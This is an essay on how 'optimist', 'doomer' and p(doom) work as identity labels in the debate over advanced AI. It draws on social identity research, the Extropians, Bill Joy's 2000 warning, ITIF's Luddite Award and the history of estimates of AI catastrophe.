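# Optimism and Pessimism as Rival Identities in the Debate over Advanced AI

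## What the two sides dispute, and when an opinion becomes an identity

The debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about how dangerous such systems will be and how fast people should build them. Participants often cast one another as optimists, who believe in humanity and want to press on, or pessimists, who have given up on humanity and want to stop. Pessimists are also called "doomers", a mostly hostile name that spread in 2022 and 2023. These are identity labels, which name a kind of person rather than make a claim that can be true or false. Evidence can count for or against the claim that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, but it is much less clear what evidence would count against the statement "She is a doomer."

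"Advanced AI" usually means systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Writers often use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at about that level and "superintelligence" for one that far outperforms the best human experts. Nobody has drawn a sharp line between the two, and most arguments about the danger do not depend on one.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a modern system on examples and feedback rather than writing out its aims line by line, and a system that behaves well in training may behave differently in situations the training did not cover. People can repair this fault in a weak system, but some fear they might be unable to repair it in a system more capable than they are.

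An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. Many people in the debate give a probability, called p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. They disagree about that number, how much delaying advanced AI would lower it, what would be lost by waiting, and whose interests count.

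### Four meanings of optimism

"Optimism" can mean a forecast that advanced AI will probably turn out well, a hopeful temperament, a policy preference for building quickly with few restrictions, or loyalty to humanity. G. K. Chesterton wrote about optimism in this last sense in the chapter "The Flag of the World". The Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy describes it as "a primal oath of loyalty", a love for the world that needs no reason.

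None of the four implies another. A cheerful doctor can give a patient poor odds, and parents who believe a bad prognosis do not love their child less. Two people who care about humanity can also favor different policies. One may want AI soon because it might cure diseases that are killing people now, while the other wants it later because it might kill people. An anxious temperament does not determine which policy someone favors either, since an anxious person may fear cancer more than AI.

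The link that people most readily assume runs from forecast to policy. Whoever thinks AI dangerous must surely want to slow it down. A little arithmetic is enough to break that link. Delay is worthwhile if

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (what is at stake) > (benefits lost by waiting).

Suppose that 100 units of value are at stake and that a pause loses 1 unit because cures and wealth arrive late. If the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, it saves 0.02 × 100 = 2 units on average and is worthwhile. With a cut of only 0.5 points, it saves half a unit, which is less than the delay loses. The break-even point is a cut of 1 point.

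Ann has a p(doom) of 30%, but she expects a pause to lower it only to 29.5%, because she thinks rivals would evade the pause and researchers would learn little from it. Ben has a p(doom) of 3% and thinks a year of testing would lower it to 1%. On these numbers, Ann should oppose the pause and Ben should favour it. Someone with a p(doom) below 1% could not justify this pause even if it removed all the risk, but above 1% the level alone does not determine whether someone should favour it. Carla agrees with Ann on every probability but may still favour the pause, because she counts future generations and so thinks 1,000 units are at stake, which makes the half-point reduction worth 5 units.

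The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through a much fuller version of this problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people now alive, and likens superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

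The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. With 60 years instead, the threshold drops to about 33%. It also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety research lower the risk over time, the best plan is to launch almost immediately if the starting risk is low, and otherwise, in most cases, to wait some years, usually fewer than ten. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the danger soon shrinks. Very slow progress also favours one because waiting reduces the risk so little, which is Ann's reasoning. Never launching is best only if the starting risk is extreme and safety research makes almost no progress.

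Bostrom sets future generations aside, and warns in the forum version of the paper that a verdict on the best timeline would also have to consider other important factors. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had asked what risk humanity as a whole should accept, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. Binder added that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept more risk.

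So Bostrom can argue for haste without an optimistic forecast. Those at the other end of the debate don't perfectly fit their label either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban, regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. Yet by Bostrom's account, they too seem to want it built eventually, after a very long delay.

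### How an opinion becomes an identity

Social identity theory begins to explain why people treat the four meanings as one package even though they are easy to separate. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) wanted to supplement an older view that groups turn hostile when their interests clash. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had shown this at boys' holiday camps, where competition between groups broke up friendships the boys had already formed. Tajfel and Turner defined social identity as the part of people's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. They argued that people like to think well of themselves, and so look for comparisons that favor their own group.

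The main evidence came from experiments with nearly meaningless groups. Experimenters split children or adults at random but told them the split was based on their performance on a trivial task. Each person then divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each one's code number and group. Nobody could award money to themselves, the participants never met, and the groups had no quarrel. People still favoured their own group, although fairness also influenced them. They even tended to give up money for their own side to widen the gap between the groups. In an invented example, they would lean towards giving 10 to their own member and 5 to the other group's, rather than 12 to each. The favouritism persisted when experimenters told participants that the groups were random.

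Participants in the experiments may only have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports after the sessions, very few participants showed any idea of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act on it. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) renews the objection and adds that the experiments removed merit, need, past favours and everything else that normally guides people when they share money, so bias showed up more cleanly than it does in life. The critics have a point about the size of the effect. *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* reports that a meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues found that people do cooperate more with their own group, but that the effect is small to medium. A bare category can therefore produce favouritism, but this falls far short of hatred.

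Tajfel and Turner also thought that members of a group must see the membership as part of who they are, and that being called a group by outsiders is not enough. But they added that a description everyone else agrees on can, in the long run, be a powerful cause of people seeing themselves that way. This may be one reason people sometimes adopt a name that began as an insult.

Political scientists applied the theory to party politics and used the term affective polarization for dislike of the other side as people, rather than disagreement with its views. *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, 2012) traced this dislike through American surveys. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats and Republicans continued to rate their own party at about 70, but their rating of the other party fell by about fifteen points after 1988, to just above 30 in 2008. In 1960, about one in twenty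 said they would be displeased if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. In 2008, 27% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said it would upset them. The question's wording had changed and the interviews had moved online, so the true rise may be somewhat smaller. People's policy views were only weakly related to how much they disliked the other party.

The political scientist Lilliana Mason found something similar for the labels "liberal" and "conservative". The preference for marrying within one's ideological group was 30 percentage points higher among people who identified most with such a label than among those who identified least, The Intercept (2018) reported. Positions on issues had less than half that effect.

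Hobolt, Leeper and Tilley (2020) showed in *Divided by the Vote* that an opinion, like a party, can become a source of identity, and that this can happen quickly. In 2015 fewer than one in ten British voters named the European Union among the two most important issues facing the country. The two sides had no names until the referendum campaign. "Leave" and "Remain" came from the Electoral Commission, which wanted a clearer question than one answered "Yes" or "No". After the 2016 vote, Leavers and Remainers stereotyped each other and showed prejudice about as strongly as supporters of rival parties did, and the new division cut across party lines.

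Hobolt and colleagues argue that an opinion becomes an identity only when people define themselves by it, prefer those who share it to those who do not, and start to judge other matters through it. This tends to happen when events force people to take sides. A referendum is only partly comparable to the debate over AI, because it allows just two answers and there are many possible answers to the question of what to do about AI.

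Identity can also distort how people judge evidence. In identity-protective reasoning, people judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them against their own group. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, point out that this can make sense for the individual. One citizen's mistake about climate change has no effect on the climate, but citizens who hold a view their friends reject may lose those friends' trust. (The argument applies less well to a minister or the head of an AI company, whose mistakes can have large effects.) Kahan and colleagues also stress that factual questions rarely become tests of loyalty, and note that Americans do not divide by party over antibiotics.

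Kahan and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 on 1,111 American adults, who read a small table of results from a made-up study. The study concerned a skin cream for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others. Such tables are easy to misread. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others, so the cities with gun control did better. Readers who compare only 223 with 107, as is easy to do, would conclude the opposite.

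In the experiment, 59% of people got the answer wrong. Political party made no real difference when the question was about skin cream, but when it was about guns, people did better if the right answer suited their side. That gap was larger among people who were good with numbers (45 percentage points) than among the less numerate (25 points).

That last result became famous but has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the test with 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, on gun control and four other disputed subjects. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side, but skill with numbers helped them just as much when it did not. Earlier attempts by other teams to repeat the result had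 mostly failed or been mixed, though one in Australia succeeded. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports a similar bias but is inconclusive on whether numeracy makes it worse. So there is good reason to think that identity somewhat biases how people read evidence, but little reason to think that the bias is worse in clever people. They do not seem to be exempt either, which matters in a debate full of people who are good with numbers.

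### Signs of a label at work

Outsiders can't be sure whether a writer is protecting an identity, but one sign is that people discuss motives instead of answering arguments. Ben says that a pause would cut the risk by 2 points, and someone replies that he is frightened of change or enjoys the attention. Either may be true, but that doesn't show whether his estimate is right. A person's motive is a fair reason to check a claim more closely, particularly when readers have to take the speaker's word for it, but they still need to check the claim itself.

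Harsh language is weak evidence that an opinion has become an identity. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, yet he goes on to discuss Bostrom's paper and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and finds things to admire in both men. The word "doomer" is not proof either, since Bostrom uses it to describe assumptions that disaster is highly probable rather than the people who hold them.

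Another sign that an opinion has become an identity is that listeners infer a whole set of other beliefs from it. For example, a listener hears that Ann's p(doom) is 30% and concludes that she wants a ban, dislikes technology and has stopped saving for retirement. Tajfel and Turner expected people to treat members of the other side as interchangeable, and to do so more as relations between the groups come closer to open conflict. It helps to ask which of the four kinds of optimism or pessimism a person has expressed and which the listener has assumed.

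Reactions to a change of mind can also show that an opinion has become an identity. Suppose Ben reads some new work on testing, decides that a year of it would gain only half a point, and stops supporting the pause. He has revised one estimate by 1.5 points. If his friends ask who talked him into it, and his old opponents welcome him to their side, both groups are treating his estimate as membership in a group. Tajfel and Turner observed that the more intense the conflict, the greater the disgrace of being a "renegade" or "traitor". They thought it hardly possible that any boy in Sherif's camps would have changed sides, even though some had friends in the other group.

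## 1990 to 2021: optimism as a creed and alarm as Luddism

Several of the people who now disagree most sharply about AI once belonged to the Extropians' mailing list. The Extropians were mostly libertarian futurists who gathered around the magazine *Extropy*, which the philosopher Max More helped to found in 1988. "Extropy" was their word for a measure of intelligence, vitality and growth. They wanted to end aging, settle space and eventually merge with intelligent machines, and they made optimism part of the group's identity.

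### Dynamic optimism

More wrote his first essay on "dynamic optimism" in 1990, as he recalled in *New Dynamic Optimism essay* (1997). By the middle of the decade it was one of the group's five principles. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined it as "fueling dynamic action with positive expectations" and contrasted it with "blind faith" and "stagnant pessimism". He used faith to mean confidence that an outside power, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve people's problems, and pessimism to mean gloom that stops people from trying. He thought such faith made people passive. Dynamic optimists, in his account, admit their problems but do not let them dominate their thinking.

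This creed combines at least three of the four meanings of optimism: a forecast (progress will continue), a temperament (joyful, with no whining) and a policy preference (free markets, and no central control by experts). More did favor "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies, but he also scorned environmentalists for their "irresponsible doomsday predictions". When a creed ties a forecast to an attitude, a member who comes to expect disaster from some technology may also seem to have lost the right attitude.

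Extropians held the principles "to various degrees", as More put it, so membership did not require full agreement. They still showed signs of a group identity. The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and a habit of taking upbeat new names. More, for example, was born Max O'Connor.

In September 1998 the list argued about what to call its optimism. Dan Fabulich preferred "critical optimism" to "dynamic optimism" because he constantly had to explain "dynamic". More (1998) replied that he wanted a contrast with "passive", but two days later, in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998), he suggested "practical optimism". Broderick (1998) found that musty and Victorian, while Anders Sandberg (1998) thought it sounded good. Damien Sullivan (1998) had once recited the principles to explain the philosophy to someone and thought he sounded like a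 cult member. He rather liked "critical optimism" because it looked like a contradiction and might make people stop and ask. More settled on "practical" in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998), and added that "practical optimism means critical optimism".

One member who disliked the change later asked in capital letters what had come over the community. A reply from October 2000 compared the old term to salespeople who chased fixes that never worked: "Very dynamic, very optimistic, and very useless." These people wanted an optimism that could survive criticism, and some knew that it sounded like a sales pitch to outsiders. But they were arguing over the adjective, and optimism itself remained one of the principles.

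Two of the best-known people to warn about AI belonged to this group. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Nick Bostrom joined in the 1990s, and one of his earliest hires at the institute was Sandberg, a fellow member. Eliezer Yudkowsky was prominent on the list too. *A double feature on the extropians*, which draws on the archive, expresses surprise at how much of the modern argument about AI and existential risk members had already covered in 1996.

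Yudkowsky started out as an enthusiast for superintelligence and later reversed his view. In January 2026 he debated AI online with More, Sandberg and another veteran of the list, Natasha Vita-More. More emphasized that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AGI could help. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that broke it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who places himself firmly in the pro-AI camp, describes the tension as one between "doomers" and transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. The division is odd because all four debaters came out of the same transhumanist circle. "We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the others, though she added that they were not aligned. Yudkowsky once shared his old friends' hopes for what a superintelligence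 could bring, so he differs from them mainly in his forecast of what it would do.

### Bill Joy and his critics

In April 2000 a warning from inside the computer industry reached a much larger audience. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Joy read a passage in Kurzweil's new book about people who come to depend on machines so heavily that they can no longer turn them off. He learned only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy wrote that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, but that "simply saying this does not dismiss his argument".

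Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves and so spread after a single accident, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and protected information, but small groups or even individuals might use the new technologies if they had the knowledge. Joy thought defenses would come too late or be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against, and that escaping into space would leave most people behind.

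He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that enforcement would be harder this time because the new technologies were mostly commercial, and inspectors would have to look inside private companies on an unprecedented scale.

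Joy also quoted two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil, who remarked that people had always accused him of being an optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of almost 50%. Joy insisted that he was not a Luddite and ended by saying that he remained optimistic that people would confront the dangers.

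John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, answered Bill Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They agreed that he was no Luddite but thought he had tunnel vision, because he looked at technologies and left out the society around them. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists predicted a nuclear apocalypse. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbors and treaties then greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable barely a year before Joy wrote, but consumer boycotts and protests had already changed its prospects.

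Brown and Duguid also objected that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. They pointed out that a warning can prevent the thing it predicts. Thomas Malthus expected population growth to bring starvation, and H. G. Wells expected technology to crush society. Brown and Duguid believed both men had helped to prevent those futures by alarming people into action, and they thanked Joy for doing the same.

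This is a good argument against fatalism, but it gives no reason to ignore alarms, because it works only if somebody raises them and others listen. It is also less reassuring about accidents that must not happen even once. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl contributed a good deal to the nuclear industry's troubles, but Joy worried about technologies whose first big accident might leave no chance to respond.

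The forecasts on both sides have a mixed record. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence or common sense of a five-year-old, a claim language models have since made obsolete. Joy thought an intelligent robot was possible by 2030, which now looks far less fanciful than it did. But he also thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely to come within 20 years, and it did not.

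The Extropians were harsher. Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". It argued that six billion people would never agree to it, so responsible people would give up the technologies while hateful and ambitious people would not, and that billions would be left to die of diseases the technologies might cure. It also called aging a "serial extinction" that kills people one at a time, and Bostrom used similar reasoning 26 years later when he compared superintelligence to risky surgery. The essay granted that runaway AI was a real danger, and proposed developing protections and merging with the machines so that there would be no "us" and "them".

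The quarrel was therefore partly about whether a global halt was possible and what people would lose from one. The essay's author acknowledged that it was also about values. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival inadequate. He complained that Joy wanted "to protect our dominance" by blocking the development of smarter and more powerful beings.

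### Loyalty to humanity

Joy would hardly have been embarrassed by that complaint. Whether people should side with their own species became a separate dispute, in which the cautious side claimed to be the loyal one.

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, carried the idea to an extreme in *The Artilect War* (2005). He imagined a future split over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. The "Cosmists" regard building them as humanity's highest purpose. The "Terrans" think no purpose is worth the risk that the machines will wipe people out, and they are willing to fight while they still can. De Garis expected the war to kill billions but still sided with the Cosmists, with misgivings. The book is speculation, and its two camps leave little room for people who would build such machines only under certain conditions. But the Terrans fight because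 they want humanity to go on existing, so they are not pessimists about humanity.

A similar argument reportedly took place at a birthday party for Elon Musk in California, in 2013 or 2015 depending on the account. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and he called Musk a "speciesist" for worrying about what it would do to people. In Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023), Musk replies that he is pro-human. Musk has told the story many times and Page has said little about it in public, so the public record is mostly one side's version. Tegmark was not neutral either, since Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research through the institute that Tegmark led.

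The word "speciesist" comes from animal ethics, where it describes someone who gives a creature's interests less weight just because of its species. There is a serious argument for Page's view. If a machine could enjoy its life and suffer, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should make it matter less. But someone can accept that and still object to machines replacing humanity, just as a person can care about animals without wanting them to replace people. And nobody knows whether advanced machines would have experiences at all. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, later took up a similar theme.

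On Tegmark's account, Page was hopeful about the future of intelligence, whether or not it was human, while Musk was more pessimistic about machines because he was attached to people. These disputes therefore fit poorly with the common picture of optimists as the people who believe in humanity.

### The Luddite Award

The original Luddites were English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. Joy had felt obliged to say he was not a Luddite, and 15 years later the word became the name of a prize.

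In January 2015 Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It called research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Nearly 7,000 people, including many senior members of the field, had signed by the time a leading AI magazine printed the letter. That summer, more than a thousand scientists and technologists signed another letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

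The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, had recently begun giving annual Luddite Awards. ITIF (2015) wanted to shame the ten people or organizations that had done most "to smash the engines of innovation". According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, the main winners for 2014 were states that stopped the carmaker Tesla from selling directly to customers. The post, on a computing society's blog, calls the awards "dumb". In December 2015 ITIF nominated "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, including Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The other nominees included campaigners against "killer robots", states that limited automatic license plate readers, and California's governor, who had vetoed radio chips in driver's licenses.

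Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Tegmark replied on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015). They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the letters, and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the field's theory, had also worried about machines more capable than people. Russell and Tegmark wrote that if Turing, Wiener, Musk and Bill Gates were Luddites, "then the word has lost its meaning". They said they wanted to keep AI research going by making sure it stayed beneficial.

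Russell and Tegmark also answered the claim that superintelligence was too far off to bother with. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, had written that this "should not be debatable", but surveys of AI researchers gave dates ranging from fairly soon to never. The two argued that the hardest safety problems might take decades to solve, so it made sense to start early.

After a month-long public poll, ITIF announced in January 2016 that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote, the largest share among ten nominees. Atkinson answered "No, of course not" to the question of whether Musk and Hawking were really Luddites. He called them pioneers who had nevertheless given "aid and comfort" to a growing hostility to technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk to advance AI research.

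ITIF gave a Luddite award to people its president did not consider Luddites. It defended the award by arguing that their words had harmful effects, a claim that can be tested against evidence. It said unnecessary panic would frighten the public and policymakers and discourage public and private investment in AI, which would delay gains in productivity, jobs and wages.

The evidence at the time was against ITIF's claim. Russell and Tegmark noted that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate had heated up. Their main example was OpenAI, which Musk and its other founders had just launched with pledges of a billion dollars, though it received far less in donations. Worry about AI had helped lead to the company's founding. Rising investment doesn't prove that the warnings did no harm, since it might have risen faster without them. But ITIF needed some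 evidence of lost funding, and investment was growing.

Atkinson's fear had some basis, because the field had lost funding before. In 1973 a critical report led a British research council to slash its support for AI, and another slump followed in the late 1980s. Both times, however, funders were disappointed that AI had fallen short of what had been promised, rather than frightened of it. Russell and Tegmark also feared a loss of confidence, but they thought accidents would cause it, and gave the stock market's "Flash Crash" as an example.

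The label also obscured what its targets had asked for. Bolton (2016) reported in the Independent article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that the winners had earned the prize through the letter on autonomous weapons, although ITIF had listed the campaign against those weapons as a separate nominee. A reader could easily have missed that many of these "Luddites" had only asked for more research.

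### Doubt as a political tool

ITIF had accused people worried about AI of endangering funding for the field. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, asked instead whether people with money at stake might spread doubt about superintelligence. In *October Newsletter*, he introduced two papers on the subject and compared the debate with the one over global warming, where much of the danger also comes from highly profitable industries.

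The pattern that worried Baum dates from the 1950s, when tobacco companies answered evidence that smoking causes cancer by insisting that the science was unsettled and that regulation would therefore be premature. Fossil fuel companies later made much the same argument about climate change. Baum distinguished doubt expressed to understand a subject from doubt expressed for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation or protecting research funds, and he accepted that one statement can serve both purposes. He found only small hints of the second kind in the AI debate, but he expected more if regulation became a serious prospect.

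The analogy with tobacco holds for the incentives, because AI was already valuable to some of the world's largest companies and rules could cost them money. The situation with AI is worse in one respect. Scientists outside the tobacco industry studied the effects of smoking, but many of the people who understand AI best work for the firms that build it.

The comparison with tobacco is much weaker when it comes to the evidence. Tobacco companies were disputing a large body of research on an existing product that was already killing people. In 2018 superintelligence did not exist, and independent experts disagreed about whether it was possible, let alone dangerous. An honest, well-informed person could therefore be a skeptic, whereas it became very hard for such a person to deny that smoking causes cancer. Unlike the tobacco companies, AGI developers rarely dismissed the risks; a survey of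 45 projects had found only two that did. Baum noted that companies might also express concern in order to look responsible and head off regulation, so the profit motive could lead a firm to exaggerate the danger as well as to downplay it.

In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum (2018) conceded that it is often hard to tell which claims about superintelligence are false. His clear example of a false one was the psychologist Steven Pinker's statement that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI. People can check whether such projects exist, but they cannot check in the same way whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

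One remedy in GCRI's summary of *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* is to "create reputational costs" for people who spread misinformation. Public correction seems fair for a claim like Pinker's. But applying the remedy to disputed forecasts would punish honest doubters much as ITIF had punished honest worriers, with "denier" as the insult instead of "Luddite". Researchers who fear for their reputations may also keep quiet, a problem relevant to a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger about AI and human extinction.

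## 2022 and 2023: how "doomer" and p(doom) came to sort people

"Doomer" became the usual insult in the debate over AI, rather than "Luddite" or "denier." People had already used the word for well over a decade in arguments about other disasters. It suggested that someone had given up, which poorly describes most people who worry about AI.

### From peak oil to AI

By 2008 "doomer" was a familiar word on internet forums about "peak oil", the point after which oil production would decline. Many members believed this decline would bring down industrial society, and some called themselves doomers. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian, ran a website that urged readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes for the collapse and consider not having children. A US Army Ranger told his fellow doomers to adopt a positive attitude. Some doomers had resigned themselves to the collapse, while others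 were preparing to live through it.

The word "doomer" took on a gloomier meaning in 2018, when users of the message board 4chan were mocking various groups with cartoon characters whose names ended in "-oomer", after "boomer". The "Doomer", who appeared that September, was a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". The word reached a wider public in 2019, when the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued that people should stop pretending they could prevent a climate catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann criticized a similar paper by the sustainability professor Jem Bendell, saying its "doomist framing" would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change.

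Mann's objection works against people who think nothing can be done, but few of those called AI doomers think that. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer. A person may think extinction is plausible enough to be worth sacrifices to prevent, highly probable but still worth fighting, or inevitable and not worth fighting. The explainer describes the third view as uncommon when it comes to AI and attributes the first to many researchers and heads of AI companies. "Doomer" can therefore cover both Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to ban the technology OpenAI is trying to build.

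### How p(doom) became a badge

The notation comes from probability theory, where p(rain) means the probability of rain. Its earliest known user was a critic, the programmer Tim Tyler, who wrote "p(doom)" in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had helped to start. In 2010 Tyler advised anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" not to consult a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their dollars to save the world. He meant the institute where Yudkowsky worked, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A LessWrong reader who later searched for other uses found none until late 2021, when the safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published discussion with MIRI. Shah may have reinvented it, or people may already have been using it in private.

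The term p(doom) was a handy shorthand because two researchers who both call a risk "serious" may mean 2% and 60%, and they will find this out only if they give numbers. It spread well beyond researchers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 the following March. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her p(doom), she called herself an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she replied, "No, no, more like 15%," in an exchange quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*. Khan evidently did not share the interviewer's assumption that an optimist expects no danger.

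"What's your p(doom)?" became a way to start a conversation at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for AGI, only for them to trade p(doom) instead. He argued that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how things work, and that most have never learned to give probabilities that match how often they turn out right. He thought people used the number socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He preferred to ask people for the minimum policy they thought would prevent extinction. Readers objected that this leaves open whose policy he means and how much remaining risk would count as prevention.

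One defense of the number lends some support to his complaint. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of asking an employee of a leading AI company for a p(doom) in order to decide what to discuss. An answer of 80% would lead to a discussion of what people in that job should do. The piece takes an answer below 1% as a sign that the employee probably does not know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Asking for the number first may save time, but it sorts people before they have given their reasons.

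P(doom) is more useful when two people's answers are very far apart. On the online show *Doom Debates*, Max Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%. That difference explains much of their disagreement about policy. A difference between 20% and 40% explains much less because, as with Ann and Ben, how much a policy would lower the risk matters more.

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, called the term a "shibboleth", a word that shows which group a speaker belongs to. He wanted people who worry about AI to stop using it. In his view, some of them gave a high number to show that they belonged, while opponents dismissed all such numbers as made up. He thought this turned "doomers" into a single group that critics could dismiss "as soon as one of them makes a bad argument". A reader replied that the belief that AI might kill everyone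 marks the group far more strongly than the term does, and is much easier to mock. That seems right, and it limits what changing the vocabulary could achieve. King could still reply that people can examine a belief, while hearing someone use "p(doom)" only leads them to accept or reject the speaker.

### What one number hides

King listed several things that p(doom) might mean, including the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the chance that it does so within 200, and the chance that people die soon after somebody builds a superintelligence. These probabilities can differ widely. In an invented example, Dana thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2100. If it arrives, she expects people to lose control permanently in half of all cases, and everyone to die in half of those.

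| What Dana means by p(doom) | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives by 2035 and everyone dies | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% |
| Superintelligence arrives by 2100 and everyone dies | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% |
| Superintelligence arrives by 2100 and people permanently lose control | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% |
| People permanently lose control, given that superintelligence arrives | 50% |

Dana could give any of these answers honestly. With 5% she would sound like a moderate and with 50% like a doomer.

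In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. He gave only about 20% to extinction and about 20% to an AI takeover, with some overlap between the two. A newspaper headline the following week gave his view as a 50% chance that AI "ends in 'doom'". Some people would not count every loss of control as doom. In *Taboo P(doom)*, one commenter imagines an AI that takes most of the universe's resources but leaves people alive and perhaps gives them gifts. The commenter still calls this an existential catastrophe, though one much preferable to extinction.

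It also matters whether people report their own estimate or one they have adjusted towards other people's. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2024 that his independent impression was above 50%, but that he gave 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Either can be sensible, but averaging many experts' adjusted estimates counts some opinions several times.

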